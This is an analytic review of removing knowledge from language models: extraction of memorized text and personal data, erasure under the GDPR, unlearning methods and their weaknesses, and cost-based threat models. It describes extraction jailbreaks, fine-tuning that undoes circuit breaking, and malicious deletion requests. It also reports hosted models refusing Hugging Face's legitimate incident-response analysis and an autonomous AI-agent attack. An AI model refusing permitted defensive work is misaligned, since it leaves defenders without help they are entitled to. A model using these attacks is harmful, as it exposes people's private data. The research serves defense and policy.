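A model has memorized a passage when its weights encode the passage closely enough for the model to reproduce it. Researchers usually look for memorization by trying to extract training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test. Researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from known training data and count a success if the model continues with exactly the other 50.

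A match doesn't always show memorization, because a capable model can also reproduce text it never trained on, for example by copying it from the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore compares the results with those for similar text from outside the training data. A failed extraction is also weak evidence that the text wasn't memorized, since a different prompt might have worked. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. These are averages for particular models, datasets and procedures, so they don't give the chance that a model has memorized any one person's address.

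In 2021, Carlini and colleagues had a language model generate large amounts of text, then used statistical tests to pick out the passages most likely to be training data. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that such attacks recovered hundreds of exact training sequences, some of them rare and sensitive. Carlini and colleagues later found that memorization increases with the size of the model, how often a passage appears in the training data, and the amount of context in the prompt. Nasr and colleagues then extracted gigabytes of training data from various models, according to *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025). They also extracted training text from ChatGPT, despite safety training meant to prevent this. *Retracing the Past* (2025) notes that fine-tuning a deployed model can also cause it to output training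 text.

Recent safeguards haven't solved the problem. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract whole books from four deployed models. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. When a model refused, they tried random variations of the request, such as different capitalization, until one worked. The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter book, counting only long passages that nearly matched the original.

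| Model | Variations needed to start | Share of the book extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

These are single runs with different settings, so they can't be used to rank the companies' safeguards. Most of the experiments on other books still in copyright extracted 10% or less. A bestseller also appears in training data far more often than a private person's address does, and repetition makes memorization more likely. The experiment shows that memorized text can get past a provider's safeguards, but it doesn't show that there is much private information to extract.

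### How often personal details come out

In the most careful recent measurement, *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tested seven older open models that had trained on emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. They listed 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from the training data to tell real details from invented ones. Across 315,000 replies, they recovered 1,843 of the email addresses (about 2%) and 1,091 of the phone numbers (about 4%).

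Most of what the models wrote was made up. When Makhlouf and colleagues sent 5,000 prompts such as "please send an email to" to a model with 1.3 billion weights, it produced an average of 1,632 different email addresses, of which only 27 were in the training data. Counting everything that looked like an email address would have overstated the leak about sixtyfold. Some of the 27 may also have been guessed rather than memorized, because many Enron addresses follow the pattern of first name, last name and company.

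Larger models leaked more. When prompted with a blank email header, a model with 160 million weights gave 6 real addresses per run, one from the same family with 1.4 billion weights gave 263, and one from another family with 6 billion gave 374. The blank header worked about as well as the opening words of real training emails, so the attacker could extract email addresses without knowing any of the training text. For phone numbers, prompting with those opening words more than doubled the number the largest model leaked.

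In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates for famous people. They asked Meta's Llama 3.2 about 28 public figures, including athletes, politicians and judges. The model always gave a precise birthday. It gave a consistent email address 58% of the time and a consistent home address 54% of the time. But a model can repeat an invented address consistently, so the last two figures don't show that it disclosed real ones. Famous people's birthdays are also mostly public already.

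Private people seem safer from casual questions. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined a large collection of facts that researchers had extracted from a frontier model. The collection gave the gender of about 270,000 people, but a phone number for only two, an email address for one and a street address for none. But it contains only what the model wrote when asked in bulk, and a targeted attack might find more.

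The risk may be higher when a company fine-tunes a model on confidential records, for example if a hospital trains one to plan follow-up care from patients' notes. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) finds that in such cases a model can memorize personal details that appear only in the notes, even though it is never trained to write them.

### Why a private address differs from published virology

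Suppose a model has memorized a private person's address, and the person has since had it taken off the web. The developer trains the model to refuse questions about the address and then releases the weights. An attacker who knows the street but not the house number can calculate the probability the model gives each of the street's 100 house numbers after the person's name, and choose the most probable one. If that fails, the attacker can fine-tune the model on other people's addresses and try again. Deeb and Roger found that retraining a model on some facts brought back others it had learned in pretraining, which suggests this could work.

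After a true deletion, the attacker can only guess among 100 houses. More computation wouldn't help, because the weights no longer depend on the address. Even a model that learns quickly can't relearn the address unless someone supplies it.

Whether personal information has to be deleted depends on whether an attacker can get it elsewhere. If a data broker sells a person's address, deleting it from the model prevents little harm. Deleting a private address would keep it from anyone who couldn't find it another way. An unpublished finding about a pathogen is much the same, since deleting it would keep it from anyone who couldn't obtain or rediscover it. The deletion must also cover facts that reveal the information, such as the address of the person's husband.

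A developer that releases a model's weights has to delete any private fact that attackers can't easily find elsewhere, but a provider that keeps the weights private may not have to unless the law requires it.

### Erasure under European law

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand erasure when a company no longer needs their data, when it processed the data unlawfully, or when they withdraw their consent. Ren and colleagues explain that if the company has made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to inform others who are processing it. They suggest that data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, while suppression may be enough for hazardous knowledge.

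Whether Article 17 reaches a model's weights depends on whether they contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, addressed this in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A regulator must decide case by case, and a model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant:

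- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether or not they meant to.

The regulator has to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The law firm CMS writes in *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* that the assessment should also allow for unintended reuse or disclosure of the model. An output filter can make queries less likely to reveal an address, but a company relying on one would at least have to show that the weights are unlikely to leak.

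The EDPB opinion also gives companies a reason to make a model anonymous. If a company trained a model unlawfully but then anonymized it, and can show that running it involves no personal data, the GDPR would not apply to the model's later operation. If the personal data is still in the model, the unlawful training may affect whether later use is lawful. Another company that deploys the model is expected to have checked how the developer obtained the data. In *Do LLMs actually store data?*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons thinks this check would take considerable effort.

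Earlier that year, Hamburg's data protection commissioner had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (HmbBfDI, 2024), which argues that a language model stores no personal data. A model breaks a name such as Mia Müller into fragments like "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learns how likely one fragment is to follow another. On this view, the weights record patterns of language rather than information about a particular Mia Müller. The commissioner adds that extraction attacks take disproportionate effort and may be illegal, and that nobody can confirm the results without the training data. Denmark's regulator also holds that models contain no personal data, and compares them to statistical reports.

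The argument from fragments is weak, because a sequence of fragments can still identify someone if the model reliably produces it. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model that has memorized personal data might itself count as personal data, even if the data was public. The argument about effort is also weaker than it was, because Makhlouf and colleagues used blank email headers, and two of the four models that Ahmed and colleagues tested continued a book without any jailbreak. But results are still hard to confirm, since an attacker without the training data could not have told which 27 of those 1,632 email addresses were genuine.

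In the Hamburg commissioner's view, a person can demand erasure from the inputs and outputs of an AI system but not from the model, so a provider could presumably comply by blocking the output. But Hamburg set out this view in a discussion paper, not in a decision that a particular company's filter satisfies Article 17. The EDPB's case-by-case test doesn't approve blocking in general either, and under that test blocking is risky to rely on when the model's weights are public.

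Germany's federal data protection commissioner ran a *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* until the end of August 2025, starting from the EDPB's position that models may contain personal data. In a copyright case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, a German court held that memorized text inside a model can be an infringing copy. That ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote about it in January 2026. The court did not interpret the GDPR, but it treated model weights as able to hold a particular text, which is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's account of how models work.

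### Retraining, shards and noise

If a company finds every copy of someone's data and retrains its model without them, the new model can't contain anything that only those copies revealed. To spread the cost of retraining, Liu suggests collecting deletion requests and satisfying them together the next time the company retrains, perhaps once a year. Article 17 requires erasure without "undue delay", so regulators would have to decide how long a wait is acceptable. The company could suppress the data in the meantime.

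SISA splits the training data into N shards and trains a separate model on each. Deleting a document requires retraining only the model whose shard contained it, which takes about 1/N of the compute of a full retraining. The guarantee of deletion is easy to understand because the other models were never trained on the document.

The saving shrinks when requests arrive together. If k requests fall randomly among the shards, the expected share of shards to retrain is

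1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵏ.

With 20 shards, one request takes 5% of the compute of a full retraining, but 20 requests take about 64% and 100 take more than 99%. One person's address may also appear on pages in several shards. Reduced quality is a larger obstacle, because each model trains on only a fraction of the data and large models get much of their ability from training on a lot of it. Liu thinks newer techniques for merging models might make sharding more practical.

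Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one record in the first place. The training program caps the influence of each example on the weights and adds random noise to every adjustment. If p₀ is an attacker's chance of success against a model that never trained on the record, the chance against the real model is at most

e^ε · p₀ + δ,

where smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. Suppose that an attacker would guess an address correctly once in 10,000 tries without the record. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, training on the record can raise this to at most about 2.7 in 10,000. The company then has little reason to delete the record later.

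However, the guarantee covers a single record, and personal details often appear in several. If the address is in ten records, the effective ε is ten times as large. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the limit rises above 100% and guarantees nothing. Differential privacy also uses a lot of memory and makes models much less accurate. Ha and colleagues note that researchers have trained small models this way, such as VaultGemma, but think developers are unlikely to do the same for mainstream models. Liu considers it feasible for fine-tuning, so a hospital could use it when adapting a model to its records even though the original developer did not.

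None of these methods leaves proof of deletion in the finished weights. Two different datasets can produce exactly the same model, so a company that trained on the deleted record could present a training history that omits it. Liu concludes that an auditor who examines only the weights may be unable to confirm even exact deletion. A regulator would have to inspect how the company handled the data and ran the training.

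### Replacing the fact with a false one

Retraining is too expensive to do for every request, so Ha and colleagues propose a cheaper method called Whiteout. It replaces a private detail with an invented one. To protect a judge's address, for example, the provider would:

1. choose a plausible address and check that it doesn't exist;
2. have the model write about ten varied sentences that give this as the judge's address;
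3. fine-tune the model on those sentences in the ordinary way.

The aim is to break the link between the person and the detail while leaving the model's knowledge of both intact. Ha and colleagues tested this on seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. After the change, none of the models gave the true birthday, email address or home address, even when the researchers rephrased the question or repeatedly asked for a different answer. Ten sentences were enough to overwrite a detail that the researchers had taught a model with up to 1,000 examples. Protecting 500 people at once changed scores on reasoning tests by only a few points.

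Ha and colleagues also report that jailbreaks, relearning and quantization failed to recover the true details, a better record than that of the 2024 unlearning methods. The false detail is chosen at random, so it reveals almost nothing about the true one, unlike the false WHO date that always pointed to the right year. Still, these tests can't prove that the true detail is gone from the weights, since another attack might recover it.

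As a side effect, the model now outputs false information about a real person. More than 80% of its answers exactly matched the invented detail, so a user would have no reason to doubt them. The GDPR also gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, so a provider that deliberately adds false data may solve one legal problem but create another. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the same technique to plant harmful false information, and they leave how to check requests to future work.

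### Comparing the old model with the new one

A deletion can reveal the very data it was meant to protect if someone has the model from before and the model from after. A very simple model illustrates why. Suppose it stores only the average salary of ten employees, which is $50,000. One employee asks for erasure, and the company recalculates the average for the other nine, which is $48,000. Neither average reveals anyone's salary, but a person who knows both can calculate that the tenth employee earns

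10 × 50,000 − 9 × 48,000 = $68,000.

The company deleted the salary exactly as it should have, and the comparison still exposes it.

With a language model, the attacker can compare probabilities. In this invented example, the attacker has three possible addresses for someone and measures the probability each version of the model assigns to each address.

| Possible address | Before deletion | After deletion | Before divided by after |
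|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Mill Lane | 2.0% | 0.1% | 20 |
| 14 Mill Lane | 3.0% | 2.9% | 1.03 |
| 16 Mill Lane | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.9 |

The old model alone would suggest number 14. The comparison points clearly to number 12, because that is the address whose probability collapsed.

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which attackers used such comparisons to reconstruct deleted data. The comparisons can also make it easier to tell whether a record was in the training data, including the records of people who never asked for deletion.

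The developer of an open-weight model can't prevent this comparison, because people keep the old version. They could often extract the address from the old version alone, but comparing the two versions shows them where to look. This matters when a model holds millions of details and only a few are sensitive enough for someone to want them deleted. Exact deletion therefore doesn't protect a person whose data was in a version that is already public.

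A provider that keeps its weights private has more ways to protect deleted information. It can withdraw the old version, stop reporting token probabilities, and combine many deletions with a routine update so that it is hard to tell which request caused which change. An attacker who saved the old model's replies can still compare them with the new model's. Retraining from scratch probably reveals less to such an attacker than a small edit does, because two training runs differ in many ways unrelated to the deletion.

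### Deletion requests as an attack

Li, Zhu and colleagues found that someone could also use deletion requests to damage a model's knowledge of things the requests never mention. A model represents more people, places and concepts than its internal signals have separate directions for, so some of them share directions. Making the model forget one can then damage its knowledge of another, even if the two seem unrelated.

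To exploit this, an attacker chooses a target, such as a medical term, and compares the model's internal signals for it with those for thousands of items the provider would agree to delete. The attacker then asks the provider to delete the items whose signals overlap most with the target's. The provider deletes them, confirms that the model has forgotten them, and doesn't notice the damage to the target.

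Li, Zhu and colleagues tried this on two models with seven and eight billion weights, using two common unlearning methods. Another language model graded answers about each item on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, the score for knowledge about demographic groups fell from 0.850 to 0.281, although no request named any of those groups. Across the main settings, scores for the targets fell by an average of 0.331, while those for unrelated items fell by 0.082. When they requested the same number of deletions at random, the targets' scores fell by only 0.052, so the overlap seems to cause most of the damage.

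An attacker doesn't need the provider's weights for this. When Li, Zhu and colleagues chose the requests by examining a smaller model from the same family, the targets' scores still fell by 0.090 to 0.168. People making honest requests could cause the same kind of damage by accident.

The targets were general facts, medical terms and demographic groups, so the experiment doesn't show that someone could erase a model's information about a chosen private person. The attacker could also choose from as many as 100,000 items, whereas under the GDPR people can demand erasure only of their own data. If a provider checked identities, an attacker would have to recruit many accomplices or invent many people. Both unlearning methods were also imprecise. Retraining without the requested data should cause much less of this damage, because the model would learn everything else again from the remaining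 text.

Li, Zhu and colleagues propose a defense that checks each deletion request for overlap with a list of protected subjects and retrains the model on any subjects where its performance drops. The defense worked fairly well for the targeted subjects. In one test on general facts, their score had fallen from 0.842 to 0.498, and retraining brought it back to 0.800. But retraining also raised the score for the items the provider was supposed to delete from 0.377 to 0.590, which undid part of the deletion.

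## What can removal not prevent, and what does it cost?

Removal takes knowledge out of a model's weights, but the model can still regain it by reading a document that someone provides or by drawing conclusions from what it has kept. Removal also makes the model less useful to doctors, vaccine researchers and security teams, who may need the same details that an attacker would want.

### Knowledge from a document

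A language model predicts the next token from its weights and its context, which is all the text it is currently processing. Even if a developer has completely deleted the WHO's founding year from the weights, a user can paste in an encyclopedia article and ask when the WHO began, and the model can copy 1948 from the article. A search tool automates the pasting. The model writes a query, and a program runs the search and adds the results to the context.

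In the earlier notation, where Y is the founding year and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, full removal means that I(U(θ); Y) = 0. But the model's answer A depends on the context as well as the weights. If the context contains the date, the answer can still carry the full bit:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0, but I(A; Y) = 1.

No change to the stored knowledge can stop a model from using sensitive information supplied in its prompt without also damaging its ability to read. *UnUnlearning* (2024) concludes that even exact unlearning would need a content filter alongside it. *Beyond Data Filtering* predicts the same weakness in its own method, which collects knowledge of a subject in particular weights that the developer then removes.

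O'Brien and colleagues tested this on their filtered models. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of WMDP's biology papers. Each question had to be one that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models answered the questions closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with a passage that contained the answer.

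The filtered models did well on the open-book version, where the prompt included the answer. Models that also had circuit breaking were less likely to answer correctly, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever the text comes from. The same disruption would presumably make these models worse at summarizing a paper for a vaccine researcher.

Every defense failed when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model and then gave it the passage. The fine-tuning only has to undo the circuit breaking, not teach the model any biology, and in their other tests even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did that quickly.

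The open-book test is easy, since the answer is in a short abstract and finding it takes no expertise. Planning an experiment from a dozen papers that disagree would be much harder, and a model that had never learned virology might do it badly. So the test shows that filtered models can use facts they are given, but it doesn't show that they can replace an expert.

O'Brien and colleagues also point out that an attacker who can connect a model to a search tool could use the search tool directly, so the model probably adds little. This is convincing for questions like theirs, which anyone could answer by reading the abstract, but less so for a novice who doesn't know which paper to look for or can't follow it. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with both models and the internet did much better than novices with the internet alone. But the models had kept their knowledge of biology,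 so we don't know how much of the benefit would remain after removal.

Retrieval also works only if the attacker can find a document that contains the information, so it doesn't weaken the case for deleting a private address that appears nowhere else.

### Reconstruction from harmless parts

A model may also infer removed information that nobody has supplied, depending on the kind of fact. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes arbitrary facts, which a model has to learn from text that states them, from systematic facts, which follow from rules. The WHO's founding year is an arbitrary fact. An example of a systematic fact is that 2.3 is less than 8.7, which a model could still infer if a developer deleted every document that says so.

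Many scientific results fall in between. A model's other knowledge makes some candidates plausible but doesn't settle which of them are right. If γ is the average probability that a candidate the model proposes is true, then the expected ratio is

true proposals / false proposals = γ / (1 − γ).

The model generates one false proposal for every true one when γ = 0.5, and nine when γ = 0.1. Someone then has to find out which proposals are right, and it is much easier to check software than a laboratory protocol.

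Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models from two open-weight families to propose chemical formulas with certain properties and DNA changes that would regulate genes in a certain way. They counted a proposal as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. The models made more discoveries when a larger share of the facts in their training data appeared only once. A high share of such facts is a sign that many others are missing from the data, so a well-calibrated model gives more probability to statements it has never encountered, both true and false.

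So a model may still produce a fact that is absent from its training data. But Uzunoglu and colleagues didn't test removal, and they had trained the models on data from the same fields. Removing a whole field probably hinders reconstruction more than removing selected results, since the model then has less to reason from.

Maiwald and colleagues' protein models come closer to a direct test. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and close relatives, so what the models could predict about viral mutations came mostly from other proteins. The larger filtered models predicted viral mutations better than the smaller ones, but the gap between filtered and unfiltered models of the same size also grew.

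Rathi and Radford found a similar pattern in language models trained without medical text. We can describe it by supposing that the loss on medical text falls in proportion to C^(−b) in unfiltered models and C^(−b′) in filtered ones, where C is the computing used in training and b′ is smaller than b. The computing that an unfiltered model needs to match a filtered one then grows in proportion to

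C^(b′/b).

Suppose, for illustration, that b′ is half of b. If a developer uses 100 times as much compute, the filtered model improves as much as an unfiltered one would with 10 times as much. The filter's slowdown becomes ten times as large, but the filtered model still predicts medical text better than it did before. The claim that filtering works better at larger scale therefore describes the gap between the two models. A developer worried about a dangerous level of ability also has to consider the filtered model's own score.

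Part of that improvement is just better English, and part may come from medical fragments the filter missed. The models were also small by current standards, so it is unknown whether a frontier model that reasons at length would close more of the gap. Casper and colleagues list it as an open problem whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from benign data that a filter has approved.

Barez and colleagues also argue that a model that has lost one route to a chemical may propose another that uses different materials and is harder to detect, but they don't measure this. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested unlearned models with questions that take several steps of reasoning and found that supposedly forgotten facts leak through alternative lines of reasoning. Recovery attacks sometimes worked better with these questions than with direct ones. But unlearning often only hides facts, so these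 models may have recalled the answers rather than inferred them.

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes an experiment to distinguish reconstruction from recall. Researchers would remove a scientific result and all the knowledge that directly supports it, then ask the model to derive the result from basic principles and tools. A correct answer would be evidence of reconstruction only if the removal had worked. Training from scratch on filtered data would be the safest way to ensure that, but it would be expensive for a model capable enough to make the test interesting.

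### What neighboring subjects lose

Average scores can hide damage to the subjects closest to the removed one, as with REX, a method from *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026). REX applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks ("experts") and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Jin and colleagues add new experts, train the model so that hazardous text mainly changes those, and remove them before release. They then use a little RMU to clean up what remains.

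Cutting the experts out of one version of Qwen3.5 lowered its accuracy on WMDP biology by 48.4 points and changed its MMLU score by less than 3 points. The removal also held up fairly well under ordinary fine-tuning. After 250 million tokens, the REX model's biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while a model treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. The developer can also keep the full version for authorized users.

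But only four of MMLU's 57 subjects are biology or closely related to it. If every subject counted equally and the other 53 didn't change, a 3-point fall in the overall score would mean an average fall of about 43 points across those four. This is a hypothetical calculation, not a finding about REX, but Li and colleagues' early form of RMU had a similar effect. It lowered the overall MMLU score only slightly, while accuracy in virology and computer security fell sharply.

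More selective removal does less damage to other knowledge but may be easier to reverse. Glarou and Jaggi limited their suppression to individual medical tokens instead of whole medical documents. The model kept more of its biology knowledge, but retraining restored the medical knowledge more easily, perhaps partly because the token labels contained errors.

Removal can also make a model misleading. Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models common health questions and found that token filtering made correct answers 10 to 20 times rarer. Some of the wrong answers were mostly coherent, such as a claim that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A developer would have to train such a model to decline medical questions. This seems to work for medicine as a whole, but the filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so it might be hard to make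 them refuse questions about only one of them.

The same drop in a model's performance can be both the benefit of removal and its harm to medicine. Maiwald and colleagues' filter made the largest protein model worse at predicting what a viral mutation does. That could hinder someone designing a dangerous virus, but it would equally hinder a laboratory checking whether a vaccine will still work against a new variant. WMDP's biology questions also cover viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genetic material in gene therapies and some vaccines, so a filter built to lower the WMDP score removes medically useful knowledge. None of these experiments measured how much slower vaccine research would become.

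Barez and colleagues warn that removal can leave blind spots in cybersecurity. A model without detailed knowledge of security vulnerabilities may fail to recognize them in new situations, and so may not avoid them in the code it writes. This would matter more as models do more programming.

### Mistakes in the filter

A developer can make up for an overly broad filter fairly cheaply by training the finished model on the harmless text that the filter removed. However, *Beyond Data Filtering* cites evidence that this later training may be less effective than including the data in pretraining. It can also bring back some of the hazard, as happened when the filtered protein model was trained on non-viral proteins.

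A filter that misses hazardous documents is hard to correct. Casper and colleagues note that the developer may discover the failure only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to restart training. The alternative is to make the model unlearn what the filter let through, but this may hide the information without removing it.

This difference gives developers a reason to filter too much. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately did so to avoid missing relevant documents, and their list of suspicious terms included a word as common as "pathogen". This does little harm in a research model, but in a widely used one it would disadvantage biologists and doctors, who would have no way to appeal.

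### When Hugging Face needed help

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how a model that won't help can hinder defenders. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous agent system broke in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The system left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face wanted to use language models to work out from this log what the attacker had done and which credentials it had touched.

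Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with frontier models through commercial APIs. This required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Anthropic's Opus and Fable "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company. OpenAI, whose own models had carried out the attack, confirms that Hugging Face had already begun reconstructing it with open models when the two companies made contact.

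David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, wrote of the case that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security", as Fortune (2026) reported. Hugging Face concluded more narrowly that defenders should have a capable model ready to run themselves before an incident, and said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The safeguards that interfered used suppression rather than removal, so Anthropic could have relaxed them for a verified customer. Removal would have ruled that out unless Anthropic had kept a full version of the model. If Z.ai had thoroughly removed knowledge of cyberattacks from GLM-5.2, Hugging Face's fallback might have failed too.

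It is hard to say how badly the model would have failed. The log contained the attack commands, and a model can use information in its context. But understanding what thousands of commands were meant to achieve requires the kind of security knowledge that removal would target.

In their July letter in favor of open weights, quoted by CBS News, the technology companies argue that defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to those attackers use. The Hugging Face case supports this only in part. The attack used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and Hugging Face managed its investigation with GLM-5.2. Reading a log is easier than breaking into a company, so this doesn't show that a weaker model would be enough to prevent an attack. But the case suggests that a defender with no usable model is considerably worse off than one with a slightly weaker model.

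### The layers that remain after release

The usual reply to these limits is that removal is only one layer of defense, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend it on that basis. A provider that keeps its weights private can cover most of the gaps with other defenses, but far fewer of those defenses are available once the weights are public.

| Gap that removal leaves | What can cover it in a closed model | What remains with open weights |
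|---|---|---|
| A document or search tool supplies the knowledge | Filters on documents, requests and answers | Circuit breaking, until someone fine-tunes the model |
| The model infers the knowledge | Filters on answers, and account monitoring | The difficulty of checking the model's guesses |
| Someone trains the model on the missing text | Limits on fine-tuning, and checks on the training data | The cost of data and computing |
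| The data filter missed something | A new filter, and later a corrected model | Only what the developer caught before release |

For open-weight models, circuit breaking is the most useful addition that O'Brien and colleagues tested. It blocked the use of supplied passages and made filtered models more resistant both to prompts containing 16 example questions with answers and to direct manipulation of the model's internal signals. Combining filtering with circuit breaking would probably stop many people who download a model and connect it to a search tool without changing its weights.

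Adding circuit breaking to filtering helps much less against someone who can fine-tune the model. The two layers are meant to cover each other's weaknesses, but fine-tuning that disables circuit breaking also reopens the gap that filtering leaves. Testing each layer separately would miss this. A developer that plans to release weights should therefore fine-tune the protected model, give it the relevant papers and a search tool, and measure what it can do. The result still depends on the testers' skill. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

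## How strong must removal be for each threat model?

An attacker has no reason to recover information that a developer has removed from a model if there is an easier way to get the same help. How strong removal must be therefore depends on the attacker's other options as well as on the model.

### The cheapest of three routes

An attacker can recover the information if the weights still hold it, teach it to the model if they don't, or get it from somewhere else, such as a library, an expert or a different model. Let R be what recovery costs a particular attacker, L what relearning costs, and E what it costs to get equally useful help elsewhere. Before removal, the cheapest route costs min(R, E). Complete removal makes recovery impossible, so the cheapest route then costs min(L, E). The protection that removal adds is

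min(L, E) − min(R, E).

These costs include money, time, skill and the risk of getting caught. Giving the model a document to read counts toward E, because the attacker has to find the document first. If an unlearning method only hides the information, the attacker can still recover it, and the formula overstates the protection.

If E is lower than R, removal adds nothing, because the attacker would not have tried to recover the model's hidden information anyway. Making relearning harder helps only until L reaches E. So a developer only needs to make retraining the model at least as hard as using the attacker's next-best source of help.

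Published estimates of L mostly cover computing, which is probably the smallest part. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether getting the data is a meaningful obstacle. Maiwald and colleagues note that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a language model. Language models may be lowering that barrier. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* lists their help as one way for attackers to strip safeguards from open biological models.

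Retraining also does little damage to the rest of the model. In Maiwald and colleagues' 650-million-weight protein models, restoring viral performance closed a loss gap of 0.36 to 0.44 and raised the loss on non-viral proteins by only 0.011 to 0.026.

### A hazardous subject in four deployments

The following example uses invented costs. A group with programmers but no biologist wants help with a hazardous laboratory subject. The relevant papers are public, but hiring someone who can interpret them would cost $40,000, and no other available model is good enough. Collecting and cleaning the papers for fine-tuning would cost $20,000.

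| Deployment | Recovery (R) | Relearning (L) | Elsewhere (E) | Cheapest route before removal | Cheapest route after removal | Protection added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored API | $60,000 | Not possible | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Fine-tuning service | $5,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 | $25,000 |
| Private weights that the group would have to steal | $500,020 | $520,050 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
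| Open release | $20 | $20,050 | $40,000 | $20 | $20,050 | $20,030 |

With the monitored API, the group would need so many accounts and so much expert time that hiring a biologist would be cheaper. While that holds, suppression is enough, and removal would only take knowledge away from legitimate users. But removal behind an API also protects against the provider's mistakes. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that lowers R to $1,000, removal would be worth $39,000 until the provider patches the weakness.

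For the fine-tuning service, restoring the suppression after each customer's training and screening the training examples is cheaper than removal. These steps might raise R above $40,000, in which case removal would again add nothing. A provider that can't do both reliably has to remove the information or deny fine-tuning customers access to the hazardous version.

This group would not steal the weights, but a state agency or a disgruntled employee might, and could then post them online. From then on, the fourth row would apply to everyone. If the chance of a public leak while the information is still hard to get elsewhere is one in ten, removal adds about $2,000 of expected protection against each such group. The developer has to decide whether to remove the information before any leak, because it can't change copies that others already hold.

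Open release needs both deletion (or prevention) and costly relearning. Preparing the data accounts for nearly all of the $20,030 in the example. If someone shares a ready-made training set, L falls to $50 and removal adds only $30. If someone shares a retrained copy of the model, nobody else has to pay even that. A developer of open weights therefore has to plan for the most capable person who might retrain the model and share it, not for the average user.

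If a competitor releases an equally good open-weight model without removing anything, E falls to about $20, the cost of stripping that model's refusals, and removal adds nothing in any of the four deployments. This could happen soon. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has put open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Removal from one model may therefore provide only months of protection unless other developers do the same. But each developer that skips removal because someone else's model is already available gives the next developer the same excuse.

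### A private fact in the same four deployments

Now consider a private person's home address, which the person has had taken off the web. An attacker who wants to teach the address to a model has to know it already, so

L = E + the cost of training,

which is always more than E. After a complete deletion, the attacker's cheapest route is therefore E, and relearning doesn't need to be costly.

Suppression may work behind a monitored API, though a single failure reveals the whole secret. A filter that blocks a particular address also needs some record of it, perhaps in scrambled form, so the provider has to keep personal data in order to hide it.

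A customer of a fine-tuning service could train the model on other people's addresses to try to recover one that the provider suppressed. This training data would be harder to screen out than virology papers because it looks like an ordinary contact list, but deleting the address from the model avoids the problem.

If the weights leak, deletion protects the address from anyone who downloads them. It doesn't help if the thief also took the training data, so the developer has to delete the address there too. For an open release, the developer has to delete the address before releasing the first version, since people keep old copies. If removing the suppression from a model costs $20 and a private investigator would charge $3,000 to find the address, deletion raises the cost of getting the address by $2,980.

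### Matching the protection to the threat

The table applies the rule to the most common threat models. The last column draws on the experiments described in earlier sections.

| Threat model | Property required | Test that would show it | Do current methods pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice seeking hazardous help through a monitored API | Suppression | Skilled testers look for a universal jailbreak, and the provider measures how quickly it detects them | Probably, though experts have broken every system tested |
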